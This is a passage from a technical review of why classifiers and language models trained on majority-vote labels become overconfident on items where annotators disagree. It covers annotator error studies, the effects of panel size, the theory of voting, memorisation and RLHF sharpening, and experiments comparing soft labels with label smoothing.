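**Mistakes.** Mistakes are easiest to recognise when an item has a factual answer. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, a 2021 paper on image classifiers, shows a few images whose original labels contradict those given by the CIFAR-10H panel and concludes that they are mislabelled. With language, a minority answer may be a mistake or a reasonable reading.

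Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, designed a way to separate labeling errors from genuine disagreement. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. They could give a pair more than one label. At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

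Some errors were simple slips. In one pair, the first sentence describes people who made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia, and the second says that the Jesuit presence there helped to convert them. All four annotators marked a contradiction. One of them also marked the pair as "follows", but gave an unrelated explanation about a speaker who does not understand. All four later rejected that answer.

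Another pair is less clear. The first sentence gives a newspaper price that might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second puts the cost at as much as $5. One annotator labeled the pair a contradiction and later withdrew the explanation, but two other annotators found the explanation sensible. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count the label as an error because they go by the annotator's own verdict. It would have counted as valid if they had gone by the other annotators' votes.

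The annotators stood by 89% of their explanations. Counting each label once per pair, 749 of 878 labels remained, so 15% were errors by this definition. The average number of labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50. Since a pair without disagreement has one label, errors made up roughly a third of the labels beyond one per pair.

That estimate could be too high or too low. The annotators saw one another's explanations in the second round, so some may have changed their minds rather than noticed a mistake. Others may have defended a poor explanation because it was theirs. The pairs also came from a collection chosen for disagreement, and the share of mistakes could be quite different in judgments of offence or sarcasm.

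**Ambiguous items and differing annotators.** In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used the same data to estimate how much variation comes from the items and how much from the annotators. They fitted three statistical models, each with a different outcome. The table shows the estimated variance from each source in each model, on the log-odds scale.

| Outcome | Items | Annotators | Other sources |
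|---|---|---|---|
| A label differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.05 (first or second round) |
| An annotator later rejects their own explanation | 0.00 | 1.41 | not estimated |
| A judge accepts an explanation | 0.94 | 1.16 (judge), 0.02 (writer) | 0.23 (pairing of writer and judge) |

Differences between items account for about four fifths of the listed variance in departures from the consensus, partly by definition, because people can depart from a consensus only on items where they disagree. For explanations that annotators later rejected themselves, however, almost all the variance comes from differences between annotators.

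The figures support a weaker claim than Chew and colleagues' conclusion that disagreement in these data comes mostly from stable differences between people and not from shared difficulty with the text. The large variance between judges reflects differences in how readily they accept any explanation, which need not mean that they read the sentences differently. The variance from the pairing of writer and judge is closer to a difference of interpretation, since it shows that some people consistently find each other's reasoning more convincing. But it is only a tenth of the variance in that row, and, as Chew and colleagues note, two people may also agree because they share a shortcut. All these estimates of differences between people come from four annotators.

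**Values and backgrounds.** POPQUORN allows a more direct test because Pei and Jurgens know who rated each comment. On its five-point scale of offensiveness, Black annotators rated the same comments 0.29 points higher on average than White annotators did, after adjustment for age, gender and education. People aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

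Average shifts of that size probably explain only a small part of the considerable disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The analysis adjusts for differences between comments but not between individual annotators, each of whom rated 50 comments, so it probably overstates how certain the group differences are.

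Annotators' individual habits may matter more than their group membership. One of the two tasks in the 2025 LeWiDi competition was to predict how a particular annotator would label an item. Leonardelli and colleagues report that the winning team gave a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while information about age, gender and similar traits made almost no difference. Another team, which trained a smaller model, improved its results by adding nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not measure how well such systems predict the labels of new annotators.

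Annotators can also disagree because text leaves out information they need, such as the tone of voice that a recording would include. In one exchange from the competition's sarcasm dataset, Steve says "hi!" and the other person answers "hi". Four observers rated the sarcasm of the answer at 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6.

**Unclear guidelines.** None of these studies estimated how much disagreement comes from the instructions. That would require giving comparable annotators the same items under different guidelines. Aroyo and colleagues count poor task design, rater error and low-quality items as noise, which they could not yet separate from sincere differences of belief.

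The evidence therefore supports treating a split among annotators as a mixture, but it doesn't support a general breakdown into four percentages. In the one study that let annotators reconsider their labels, a minority of the labels were mistakes and most of the disagreement remained.

### Whether the annotator distribution is the right standard

Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the annotator distribution is the correct training target, not a noisy estimate of some other truth. Peterson and colleagues give a mathematical reason for a similar position. A model's expected loss on future labels weights the loss for each class by the probability that the item receives that label. Majority labels are therefore the best training targets only if every other class has probability zero, which isn't true of contested items.

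This reasoning is sound if the model's task is to predict labels from people like the annotators. It is weaker for CIFAR-10H if the task is to identify the animal. A blurred photograph may divide a panel 60–40 between cat and dog, but the animal was one or the other, and the share of such photographs that show cats need not be 60%. When readers disagree over whether a post is offensive, no comparable fact settles the question, so the case for the annotator distribution is stronger.

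Singh and colleagues' argument also depends largely on the word "legitimately". The original distribution in VariErr included labels that annotators later withdrew, and a model that matched it perfectly would reproduce them. Someone who accepts the argument still has reason to remove mistakes first.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Röttger and colleagues distinguished two ways to set up a subjective task, depending on what the labels are for. A descriptive task asks annotators for their own judgment, so differences between them are part of the result. A prescriptive task gives them one standard to apply, so a label that departs from it is an error, even if it reflects the annotator's sincere opinion. A platform with a written definition of hate speech may want a prescriptive task. If the definition clearly covers a post, a model should be close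 to 100% confident in labeling it hate speech, even if 40% of the public would leave the post up.

In DICES-350, safety experts who write guidelines for raters judged the same conversations as the crowd, and their verdict differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. A model that matched either group would therefore look overconfident when scored against the other, about safety if it matched the crowd's distribution and about danger if it matched the experts. Some of the gap may exist because the experts know the guidelines better, in which case clearer instructions would narrow it.

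Chew and colleagues consider a single shared truth defensible if most of the variance comes from items. If it comes from stable differences between annotators and from how particular annotators respond to particular items, they recommend keeping the individual labels or the distribution. The second half of this rule is more convincing than the first, because a sentence with two good readings would divide almost any panel and so add to the variance between items, yet it has no single right label. The parachute pair may be such a case.

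The second edition of LeWiDi used only subjective tasks because training with aggregated labels is, in the words of *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), "obviously inappropriate" for them. The 2025 edition added predicting individual annotators' labels as an alternative to predicting the distribution of labels. A distribution shows that 40% of people object to a post, but not which people, and a service that adapts to its users may need to know. The three best systems did both, predicting each annotator's label first and then adding up the predictions to get the distribution.

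Whether a model is overconfident therefore depends on the question the annotators answered. If they were asked what they personally find offensive or sarcastic, the natural standard is the distribution of their answers, after removing as many mistakes as possible. When a task has a written rule, the standard is the correct application of that rule, and disagreement among annotators is only indirect evidence that a case is hard to decide.

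### What small panels can show

Even where the distribution of opinion is the right standard, researchers have to estimate it from a sample. Suppose 60% of people would call a post offensive and 40% would not. If five randomly chosen people label it, the probability that they all agree is

0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ = 0.078 + 0.010 = 0.088

About 9% of such posts would therefore look clear-cut. Their soft labels would be 1 and 0, the same as hard labels, so training on them would teach the model to be certain. The table repeats this calculation for other panel sizes and adds the probability that the vote goes to the minority view and the standard error of the estimated share.

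| Annotators | Unanimous vote | Minority view wins the vote | Standard error of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 35% | 28 points |
| 5 | 9% | 32% | 22 points |
| 7 | 3% | 29% | 19 points |
| 51 | below 0.1% | 7% | 7 points |
| 100 | below 0.1% | 2% | 5 points |

Unanimity among a few annotators is equally weak evidence that everyone would agree. If every possible share was equally plausible beforehand, a unanimous vote by five people implies that, on average, about 86% of the population agrees with them. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The new labels still showed some disagreement, with an average entropy of 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the contested pairs from the same source.

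On the contested pairs, the new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of pairs from one source and 32% from the other. In one extreme reversal, three of the five original annotators had decided that a woman on a bench wearing headphones must be listening to music, but only 7 of the 100 new annotators thought so. If 7% is the true share, five random people would produce the original majority about 0.3% of the time. Nie and colleagues selected their pairs from sets of about 10,000, so chance should produce a few such reversals, but the old and new annotators may also have differed in how strictly they judged the pairs.

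Small panels are poor at showing which items are contested. Kohli drew small samples from the 100 labels for each ChaosNLI item and compared their entropy with that of the full set. The correlation was 0.44 with three labels per item, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with twenty. Small samples also understate disagreement on average. For a 60–40 split, the true entropy is 0.67, but panels of five average 0.56 because four-to-one and unanimous votes lower the average.

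Researchers still often treat such small samples as the truth. In *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025) use the annotator distribution as their "ground truth measure" of ambiguity on three datasets averaging 2.8, 3.1 and 5.6 labels per item. They found only weak correlations, around 0.2 at best, between that measure and the uncertainty of models trained on majority labels. Sampling error in the labels would lower the correlation even if a model's uncertainty exactly matched how divided people were, so these correlations understate how well the models' uncertainty tracks disagreement.

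Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025) had three annotators label each document in *Embracing Diversity*, a study of opinions on controversial topics. They removed documents on which all three disagreed, because these had no majority label for the comparison model to learn. The study was meant to preserve minority views, but this step removed the most contested documents.

Small panels are still useful for estimating averages. However opinion on a post is split, the share of five random annotators who label it "offensive" matches the population's share on average, so errors on single posts largely cancel when researchers estimate the average share across a dataset. These errors don't cancel in estimates of how much people agree, which come out too high, or in measures that compare the model with the annotators post by post.

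Larger panels reduce this random error but can't correct for an unrepresentative panel. Pei and Jurgens compared the ratings they collected with the original offensiveness scores for the same Reddit comments. White annotators' average ratings correlated with the original scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian annotators' averages at about 0.4. Part of this gap arises because a representative US sample has fewer Black and Asian annotators, which makes their averages noisier. But Pei and Jurgens also suspect that mostly White annotators produced the original scores. If they are right, a model could match the original distribution exactly and still underestimate how many Black readers would find a comment offensive, and collecting more labels from the same pool would not reveal the error.

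## Theory: why training on one label per item produces false certainty

Researchers often conflate label noise, voting and memorisation when they blame hard labels for a model's false certainty. The noise in one person's label does little harm by itself. Voting exaggerates the majority by an amount that depends on the size of the panel. A large network can also memorise its training data, which can push its confidence toward 100% whatever the labels are.

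### How the loss pulls on the scores

Training changes a classifier's scores so as to lower the cross-entropy. Let yₖ be the target for class k, zₖ the score and qₖ the probability that the softmax makes of it. Because ln qₖ = zₖ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and because the targets add up to 1, the loss on one post is

L = −Σₖ yₖ ln qₖ = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σₖ yₖ zₖ

Its slope with respect to a single score is

∂L/∂zₖ = qₖ − yₖ

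Each training step moves a class's score against this slope, raising the score if the class's probability is below its target and lowering it if the probability is above. The slope is zero when the probability equals the target.

Suppose a post has the hard label "offensive", so the target for that class is 1. The slope of the loss with respect to that class's score is −0.4 when the model gives the class a probability of 60%, and −0.01 at 99%. The slope reaches 0 only at 100%, which would require an infinite gap between the two classes' scores. Training therefore keeps widening the gap, but more and more slowly. If training could move the two scores freely, reaching 99.9% would take about ten times as many steps as reaching 99%.

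With a soft label of 0.6, the slope is 0 at 60%, where the gap between the scores is only 0.4. At 99%, the slope is +0.39, so training lowers the model's confidence. Label smoothing also gives the scores a finite stopping point, but at the typical setting that point is 95% for every post.

The annotators' own answers favour the soft target. If 60% of them call the post offensive, the expected loss on a randomly chosen annotator's answer is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67. At q = 0.99 it is

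−0.6 ln 0.99 − 0.4 ln 0.01 = 1.85

Nearly all of this comes from the minority. The confident model loses only 0.01 on each person who agrees with it, but 4.6 on each person who doesn't. A majority label of "offensive" leaves out the minority's judgments, so the model never incurs the larger loss.

The same calculation applies to a language model that learns to write a one-word verdict. The classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the target is the token for the recorded label.

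### Labels from one randomly chosen person

Suppose a model cannot tell apart 100 posts, each of which 60% of people would call offensive. Each post gets one label, from a randomly chosen person, so about 60 labels will be "offensive" and 40 "not offensive". Each hard label pulls the model's shared probability q toward 1 or 0. The "offensive" labels contribute 60(q − 1) to the slope, and the others contribute 40q. The total is 100q − 60, which is 0 at q = 0.6.

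So a model can learn the annotator distribution from hard labels, as long as the labels are random draws and the model has to give similar posts similar scores. This is also why Tao and colleagues needed only one annotation per item to correct a model's temperature.

Soft labels still make better use of limited data. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) compares soft labels with single sampled labels in a linear model with more examples than weights. If the soft labels give the exact probabilities, the fitted weights are the same as those that unlimited data would produce. With one sampled label per example, the weights also depend on which labels were drawn. Real annotator distributions fall between these cases, since five votes give only a rough estimate of the probabilities.

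That dependence on chance produces some overconfidence of its own. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of an item's features through a two-class softmax. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove that it is overconfident even when the data follow exactly the pattern it assumes and the examples far outnumber the weights. Roughly speaking, part of each score reflects accidents of the training sample, which make the predicted probabilities more extreme without helping to predict new labels. The effect shrinks as the data grow relative to the number of weights. It also depends on the function that turns scores into probabilities, and another function they studied led to underconfidence at some confidence levels.

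### What voting does to the target

Now suppose that five people label each of the 100 posts and the dataset keeps only the majority label. The chance that at least three of the five choose "offensive" is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68

About 68 posts get the label "offensive", so the model's predicted probability now settles at 68% instead of 60%. With 100 annotators per post, the majority votes "offensive" about 97% of the time. The table gives the chance that the majority view wins more than half the votes.

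| People who hold the majority view | Wins among 5 annotators | Wins among 100 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 82% |
| 60% | 68% | 97% |
| 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Adding annotators therefore brings the soft label closer to the public's real division of opinion, but makes the majority label a more extreme target.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyzes how training on majority labels affects a classifier. In its basic model, all annotators share one linear rule that gives each item a score, and each annotator independently picks a label with the probability that the score implies. Given enough items, logistic regression on all the individual labels recovers the right weights. Trained on majority labels, it learns weights in the right proportions but too large, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of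 annotators, so the classifier still picks the right labels but its probabilities are too extreme.

By a rough calculation, the factor for normally distributed features is about 0.9 times the square root of the panel size, or 9 for a panel of 100. A score gap that should be 0.4, or 60% confidence, becomes about 3.7, or 97% to 98% confidence.

Since every score is too large by the same factor, a single temperature of about 9 would correct this idealised classifier. But researchers can't find the right temperature from majority labels alone. Cheng and colleagues prove that a different panel size and different weights can produce exactly the same majority labels, given a suitable rule for turning scores into opinions. The same labels can therefore come from a public that leans slightly one way or from one that is nearly unanimous. To set the temperature, researchers need some individual labels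 or must know both the panel size and the rule.

The theory also gives a reason to use majority labels. If researchers assume the wrong rule for turning scores into opinions, adding annotators eventually stops improving the accuracy of a classifier trained on all the labels, but one trained on majority labels keeps improving slowly. Someone who needs only predicted labels, not probabilities, may reasonably prefer majority labels for training.

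Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels each, and on 441 images from CIFAR-10H on which at most 90% of annotators agreed. On both sets, classifiers trained on every label were more accurate than those trained on majority votes, and their predicted probabilities were closer to the share of annotators who chose each label. The two kinds of classifier differed little on the full CIFAR-10H set, because all annotators agree on more than 80% of its images.

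Singh and colleagues write that collapsing the annotations into one label forces models to express false confidence on ambiguous items. For panels of the usual size, voting explains only part of this. If 60% of people would choose a label, a majority of five will choose it 68% of the time, so something else must raise a model's confidence from 68% to 99%.

### Memorisation

The pulls balance at 60% or 68% only if the model has to treat similar posts alike. A large network can use details such as a rare word or an odd spelling to give each training example its own score. Opposing labels on similar posts then no longer offset each other. For a post labeled "offensive", the slope is q − 1, which is negative until q reaches 1, so training keeps raising q whether the label came from a vote, one random person or a misclick.

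Deep networks can do this. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which such networks fitted their training data even after researchers had randomized a substantial fraction of the labels.

A theorem in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) covers the extreme case where the training set contains every possible input once, each with one randomly drawn label, and the model memorises every label. Its confidence is then 1 everywhere, so its calibration error is exactly 1 minus its accuracy. If every post splits people 60–40, a memorised label matches a second random person's opinion with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the true-label ECE is 0.48. These labels are the same unbiased draws that gave the right answer when the model couldn't tell the posts apart.

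No real training set contains every possible post, so it matters how the model treats posts it hasn't seen. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) distinguishes between storing a noisy label (the trained model retains it) and expressing it (the label changes predictions on new inputs). One learner in the paper returns the memorised label for any training example, but for a new input it predicts the majority label among training examples with the same informative feature, so individual noisy labels hardly affect its new predictions.

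Memorisation therefore need not make a model worse at choosing labels, but a model can choose the best label for a new post and still give it far too high a probability. An ordinary network uses the same weights for old and new posts, so if training has enlarged those weights to fit every label, the network will probably produce large scores on new posts too.

Fitting some labels individually is also justified. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) shows that when an example resembles nothing else in the data, the best strategy is to fit its label, provided that label is more likely to be correct than any alternative. One such example is a post whose meaning depends on a slang term that occurs only once in the data. This result justifies predicting the label, but not with certainty. If every possible split of opinion was equally plausible beforehand, then after one person labels the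 post "offensive", we should expect about 67% of people to agree.

Memorising a soft label does much less damage. A model that has memorised 0.6 gives the post a probability of 60%, which is wrong only by the panel's sampling error.

### Formal comparisons of soft and hard labels

*Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) bounds the difference in a model's loss under two sets of labels in terms of the divergence between their distributions. The guarantee is therefore tighter when the training labels are close to the true distribution. If people split 60–40 on a post, a soft label of 0.65 is much closer to that distribution than a majority label is. The bound only limits how large the difference in loss can be and does not predict its actual size.

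Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, ask how large a network has to be. They study a small "student" network with one hidden layer that sorts items into two classes. Its soft labels come from an idealised "teacher" network of infinite width. To bring the average share of wrong answers during training below ε, it is enough to have a number of hidden neurons on the order of

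soft labels: 1 / (γ² ε)

hard labels: (1 / γ⁴) × ln(1/ε)

Here γ is the margin, which measures how cleanly the two classes separate. If γ and ε are both 0.01, and constants are ignored, the formulas give 1 million neurons for soft labels and about 460 million for hard ones. If the classes separate more easily, with γ at 0.1 and ε at 0.001, the formulas give 100,000 for soft labels and 69,000 for hard ones, so soft labels lose their advantage. Both formulas give sizes that are sufficient, but a smaller network might also work.

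The slope of the loss explains this. A soft target corresponds to a finite score, so the student's weights can stay close to their starting values and preserve the useful features they already compute. Hard labels keep pushing the scores up, which moves the weights further. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a student with four hidden neurons was right 95.6% of the time after training on soft labels and 88.8% after training on hard ones. With eight neurons, the figures were 96.6% and 95.8%.

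Singh and colleagues cite this work for the theoretical advantages of soft labels on ambiguous data. However, its difficult items are hard to separate but each has one correct class, with no disagreement among annotators. The theorem also concerns accuracy, not calibration. The work is evidence that soft targets can be easier for a small network to learn, which may help on subjective tasks too, but it does not explain false certainty.

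### When a reward replaces the label

Companies turn a text predictor into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. The reward depends on the answer, not on the probability the model gave it, and this changes which behaviour earns the most reward.

Suppose the reward for each answer is the share of annotators who agree with it. A model that answers "offensive" with probability p then earns on average

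0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

When 60% of annotators give the majority answer, a model that answers in proportion to their opinions earns an average reward of 0.52, while one that always gives the majority answer earns 0.60. Cross-entropy on the same annotators' answers is best when the model gives the majority answer a probability of 60%. The average reward instead rises linearly with that probability, so it is highest at 100%. This is true for a majority of any size. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a 51–49 split leads a model to give only the majority answer if reward is the only objective.

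In practice, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence between the new model's answer probabilities and the old ones. For an answer a with reward r(a) and starting probability π₀(a), the best new probability π(a) satisfies

r(a) − β (ln(π(a) / π₀(a)) + 1) + λ = 0

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

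π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a) / β)

as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in full. Take a starting model that already answers 60–40, and a weight of 0.1. The odds of "offensive" are then (0.6 / 0.4) × exp(0.2 / 0.1) = 11.1 to 1, or about 92–8. The starting model matched the annotators exactly, and the best response to the reward is to abandon that match.

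The outcome depends heavily on the penalty's weight and on what earns the reward. In the table, every model starts at 60–40.

| Reward | Best share of "offensive" at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators who agree | 65% | 92% |
| Score from an accurate model of preferences | 69% | 98.9% |
| 1 for the majority label, 0 otherwise | 80% | over 99.9% |

The middle row corresponds to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a separate model predicts people will prefer. Developers train this reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. If 60% of people prefer one answer, an accurate reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. Xiao and colleagues show that at β = 1, RLHF multiplies the starting model's odds by the odds in the preference data, so a 60–40 lean present in both counts twice and becomes 69–31. The trained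 model matches people's preferences only if the starting model had no lean. If the starting model never gives an answer, that answer's probability stays at zero however many people prefer it, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

The last row resembles reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model earns a reward when its answer matches a checkable correct one. If developers treat the majority label as the correct answer, the two work the same way, and the reward contains no information about minority labels.

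A stronger penalty slows this sharpening but doesn't remove its cause, which *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies as the goal of maximising average reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when several answers are equally acceptable and the model can't reach the ideal mixture of them, a small β favours ever fewer of them. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over the answers, which in theory makes the model match the preference data exactly. In their tests on two small models, a practical version reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41% compared with the usual method.

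### How large the effects are in a real model

These derivations describe a model trained until it can improve no further. Developers usually stop fine-tuning long before that, often after a few passes through the data, and they use techniques that keep the weights small. A pretrained language model also starts with some knowledge of how people talk about offence and sarcasm. The derivations do not predict how much of that knowledge survives fine-tuning, or how much of a model's 99% confidence comes from voting, memorisation or rewards.

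Noisy labels make the balance between averaging and memorising especially hard to predict, because the two push confidence in opposite directions. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) deliberately corrupted the labels used to fine-tune an encoder, a language model that outputs class scores instead of text. With clean labels, the encoder's average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy. It was 4.6 points below with 10% of the labels corrupted at random, and 24.3 points below with 40%. A model that had memorised the wrong labels and carried that certainty over to new items would have been overconfident, so averaging seems to have had the larger effect here. But the paper ran each noise level only once and fitted the model's temperatures on corrupted labels, which may have caused part of the drop.

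## Controlled experiments: the same model trained on hard and soft labels

Theory predicts that majority labels raise a model's confidence, but not by how much. To measure the effect, researchers train two copies of the same model on the same items, one with majority labels and one with soft labels, and test both on new items.

### A comparison on three datasets

Singh and colleagues at Microsoft published such a comparison, *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, in November 2025 and revised it in July 2026. They used ChaosNLI, the politeness ratings from POPQUORN, and 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to cover a wide range of disagreement. A pretrained network turned each item into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, and the researchers trained only a small two-layer classifier on top. The labels therefore could not change how the network represented the text or images.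 The researchers trained each version ten times from different random starting points.

| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | Hard | 51.8% | 0.367 | 0.130 |
| ChaosNLI | Soft | 55.3% | 0.319 | 0.284 |
| POPQUORN | Hard | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.232 |
| POPQUORN | Soft | 52.0% | 0.361 | 0.286 |
| CIFAR-10H subset | Hard | 78.5% | 0.596 | 0.353 |
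| CIFAR-10H subset | Soft | 78.1% | 0.406 | 0.493 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label. With soft labels, it rose on ChaosNLI and stayed about the same on the other two datasets. KL divergence fell on all three, by more than chance differences between runs could explain.

The abstract gives the average fall in KL divergence as 32%, but the paper's table implies falls of 32% for the images, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for POPQUORN, which average 20%. The benefit on the two language datasets was therefore about half the abstract's figure or less.

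The abstract also describes the soft-label models as "uncertain precisely where humans are", which is too strong. A correlation of 0.284 means the model's entropy accounts for about 8% of the variation in the annotators' entropy. On POPQUORN, the correlation is low partly because fewer than seven ratings per item give a noisy estimate of how divided people are. ChaosNLI has 100 labels per item, so that explanation doesn't apply there.

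The two versions also differed in their training settings, because Singh and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each. On POPQUORN and the images, the soft-label classifier's learning rate was one tenth of the hard-label classifier's, so each training step changed its weights less. Smaller steps can leave a model's probabilities less extreme whatever the labels are. On ChaosNLI the soft-label classifier had the higher learning rate, so smaller steps can't explain the whole pattern.

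More importantly, the experiment did not test any simpler way of lowering confidence. If a model is overconfident on average, flattening all its probabilities will bring them closer to the annotators' distributions, even if the model learns nothing about which items divide people.

### Label smoothing as a control

Kohli, a researcher at Apple, supplied that test in May 2026. Label smoothing needs no extra annotators. If it worked as well as soft labels, there would be little reason to pay 100 people to label each item. It replaces the target for class k with

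tₖ = (1 − α) yₖ + α / K

where yₖ is the hard label, K is the number of classes and α is the strength of the smoothing. Kohli compared five strengths with hard labels and with soft labels from all 100 ChaosNLI annotators. The model was DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder with 86 million parameters that had already learned natural language inference from other datasets. Kohli fine-tuned the encoder itself on 2,179 sentence pairs, tested it on 467 others, and repeated each run five times.

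| Training labels | Accuracy | KL divergence | Entropy correlation | Voted-label ECE | Error against annotators' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 76.9% | 0.226 | 0.487 | 0.036 | 0.090 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.05 | 76.5% | 0.199 | 0.489 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.1 | 76.2% | 0.182 | 0.487 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.2 | 76.4% | 0.175 | 0.483 | 0.077 | 0.052 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 77.4% | 0.177 | 0.460 | 0.099 | 0.050 |
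| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.446 | 0.201 | 0.068 |
| Soft | 77.8% | 0.136 | 0.643 | 0.098 | 0.031 |

Smoothing at its best strength improved KL divergence by 57% as much as soft labels did. A fall in KL divergence, such as the one Singh and colleagues report, is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned where people disagree. Entropy correlation separates the methods much more clearly. It stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at every strength of smoothing, no better than with hard labels, while soft labels raised it to 0.64.

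The formula explains why. With three classes and α = 0.3, the majority label gets a target of 0.8 and the other two get 0.1 each. The parachute sentence pair, on which 100 annotators split 50–50, gets the same targets as a pair on which everyone agreed. Training pulls the model toward 80% confidence on both, so distinguishing them would not improve the fit. With soft labels, the highest target is 0.5 for the parachute pair and 1 for the other, and the model can fit both only by finding something in the text that distinguishes them. Raising α lowers the majority label's target equally for every item, which can correct the average confidence but doesn't help the model learn which items are ambiguous.

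Even so, the hard-label model's entropy correlation was 0.487, so its predictions partly reflected disagreement. When Kohli repeated the experiment with a DeBERTa that had no earlier training in natural language inference, the correlation was 0.280 with hard labels and 0.497 with soft ones. The earlier training had also used hard labels, so a large number of them raised the correlation about as much as switching to 2,179 soft labels did. This fits the theory that hard labels can convey disagreement when a model treats similar items alike.

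Kohli also divided the test items into thirds by how much the annotators disagreed. The table gives the KL divergence in each third.

| Training labels | Least contested | Middle | Most contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

On the most contested third of items, the heaviest smoothing did better than soft labels because it pulled the model toward about 67% confidence on every item. On the least contested third, the same smoothing produced more than twice the error of soft labels. An experiment that tested only contested items would have wrongly favored heavy smoothing over soft labels.

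Decomposing the Brier score gives a similar result. Compared with hard labels, soft labels reduced miscalibration from 0.033 to 0.005 and raised resolution from 0.160 to 0.171. Smoothing at α = 0.3 reduced miscalibration to 0.012, three quarters of the improvement from soft labels, but raised resolution only to 0.161, about a tenth of the improvement. Most of the total gain from soft labels thus came from a better overall level of confidence, which methods such as smoothing can largely provide. The rest required knowing how people had split on each item.

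Smoothing may even make a model's uncertainty less informative. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that, across a range of large-scale tasks, smoothing consistently made models worse at selective classification, in which a model withholds the answers it is least sure of. Entropy correlation also fell slightly at Kohli's two highest smoothing strengths, which is consistent with this.

The advantage of soft labels over smoothing was larger in RoBERTa-large, an encoder with 355 million parameters. Its entropy correlation was 0.615 with soft labels and at most 0.366 with smoothing. Soft labels also gave better KL divergence and entropy correlation in all nine of Kohli's DeBERTa runs, which covered three train-test splits of the data.

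### The ranking depends on the measure

In Kohli's comparison, the hard-label model had the lowest voted-label ECE, at 0.036, against 0.098 for the soft-label model. The order reversed when error was measured against the share of annotators who chose each label, with 0.090 for the hard-label model and 0.031 for the soft-label model. A developer who followed the usual practice of choosing the model with the lowest ECE would have chosen the one whose probabilities were furthest from human opinion. The reversal between the invented models H and S therefore also occurs on real data.

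Temperature scaling barely helped the hard-label model, lowering its KL divergence only from 0.226 to 0.212. Kohli fitted the temperature to majority labels and got about 1.05, which hardly changed the probabilities. This agrees with the proof by Tao and colleagues that majority labels give too low a temperature. For the smoothed and soft-label models, Kohli fitted the temperature to annotator distributions. The best smoothed model had a KL divergence of 0.161 and an entropy correlation of 0.494, still much worse than the soft-label model's 0.127 and 0.654. Kohli did not try fitting the hard-label model's temperature to annotator distributions. Doing so would probably have closed a good part of the gap in KL divergence, but the smoothed models' results give no reason to expect much change in entropy correlation.

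### How many annotators soft labels need

Few datasets have 100 labels per item. To find out how many are enough, Kohli drew smaller samples from the ChaosNLI annotators, trained DeBERTa on the resulting soft labels, and tested it against the labels from all 100 annotators. Training on soft labels from all 100 improved on hard labels, and the table shows what percentage of that improvement each sample achieved.

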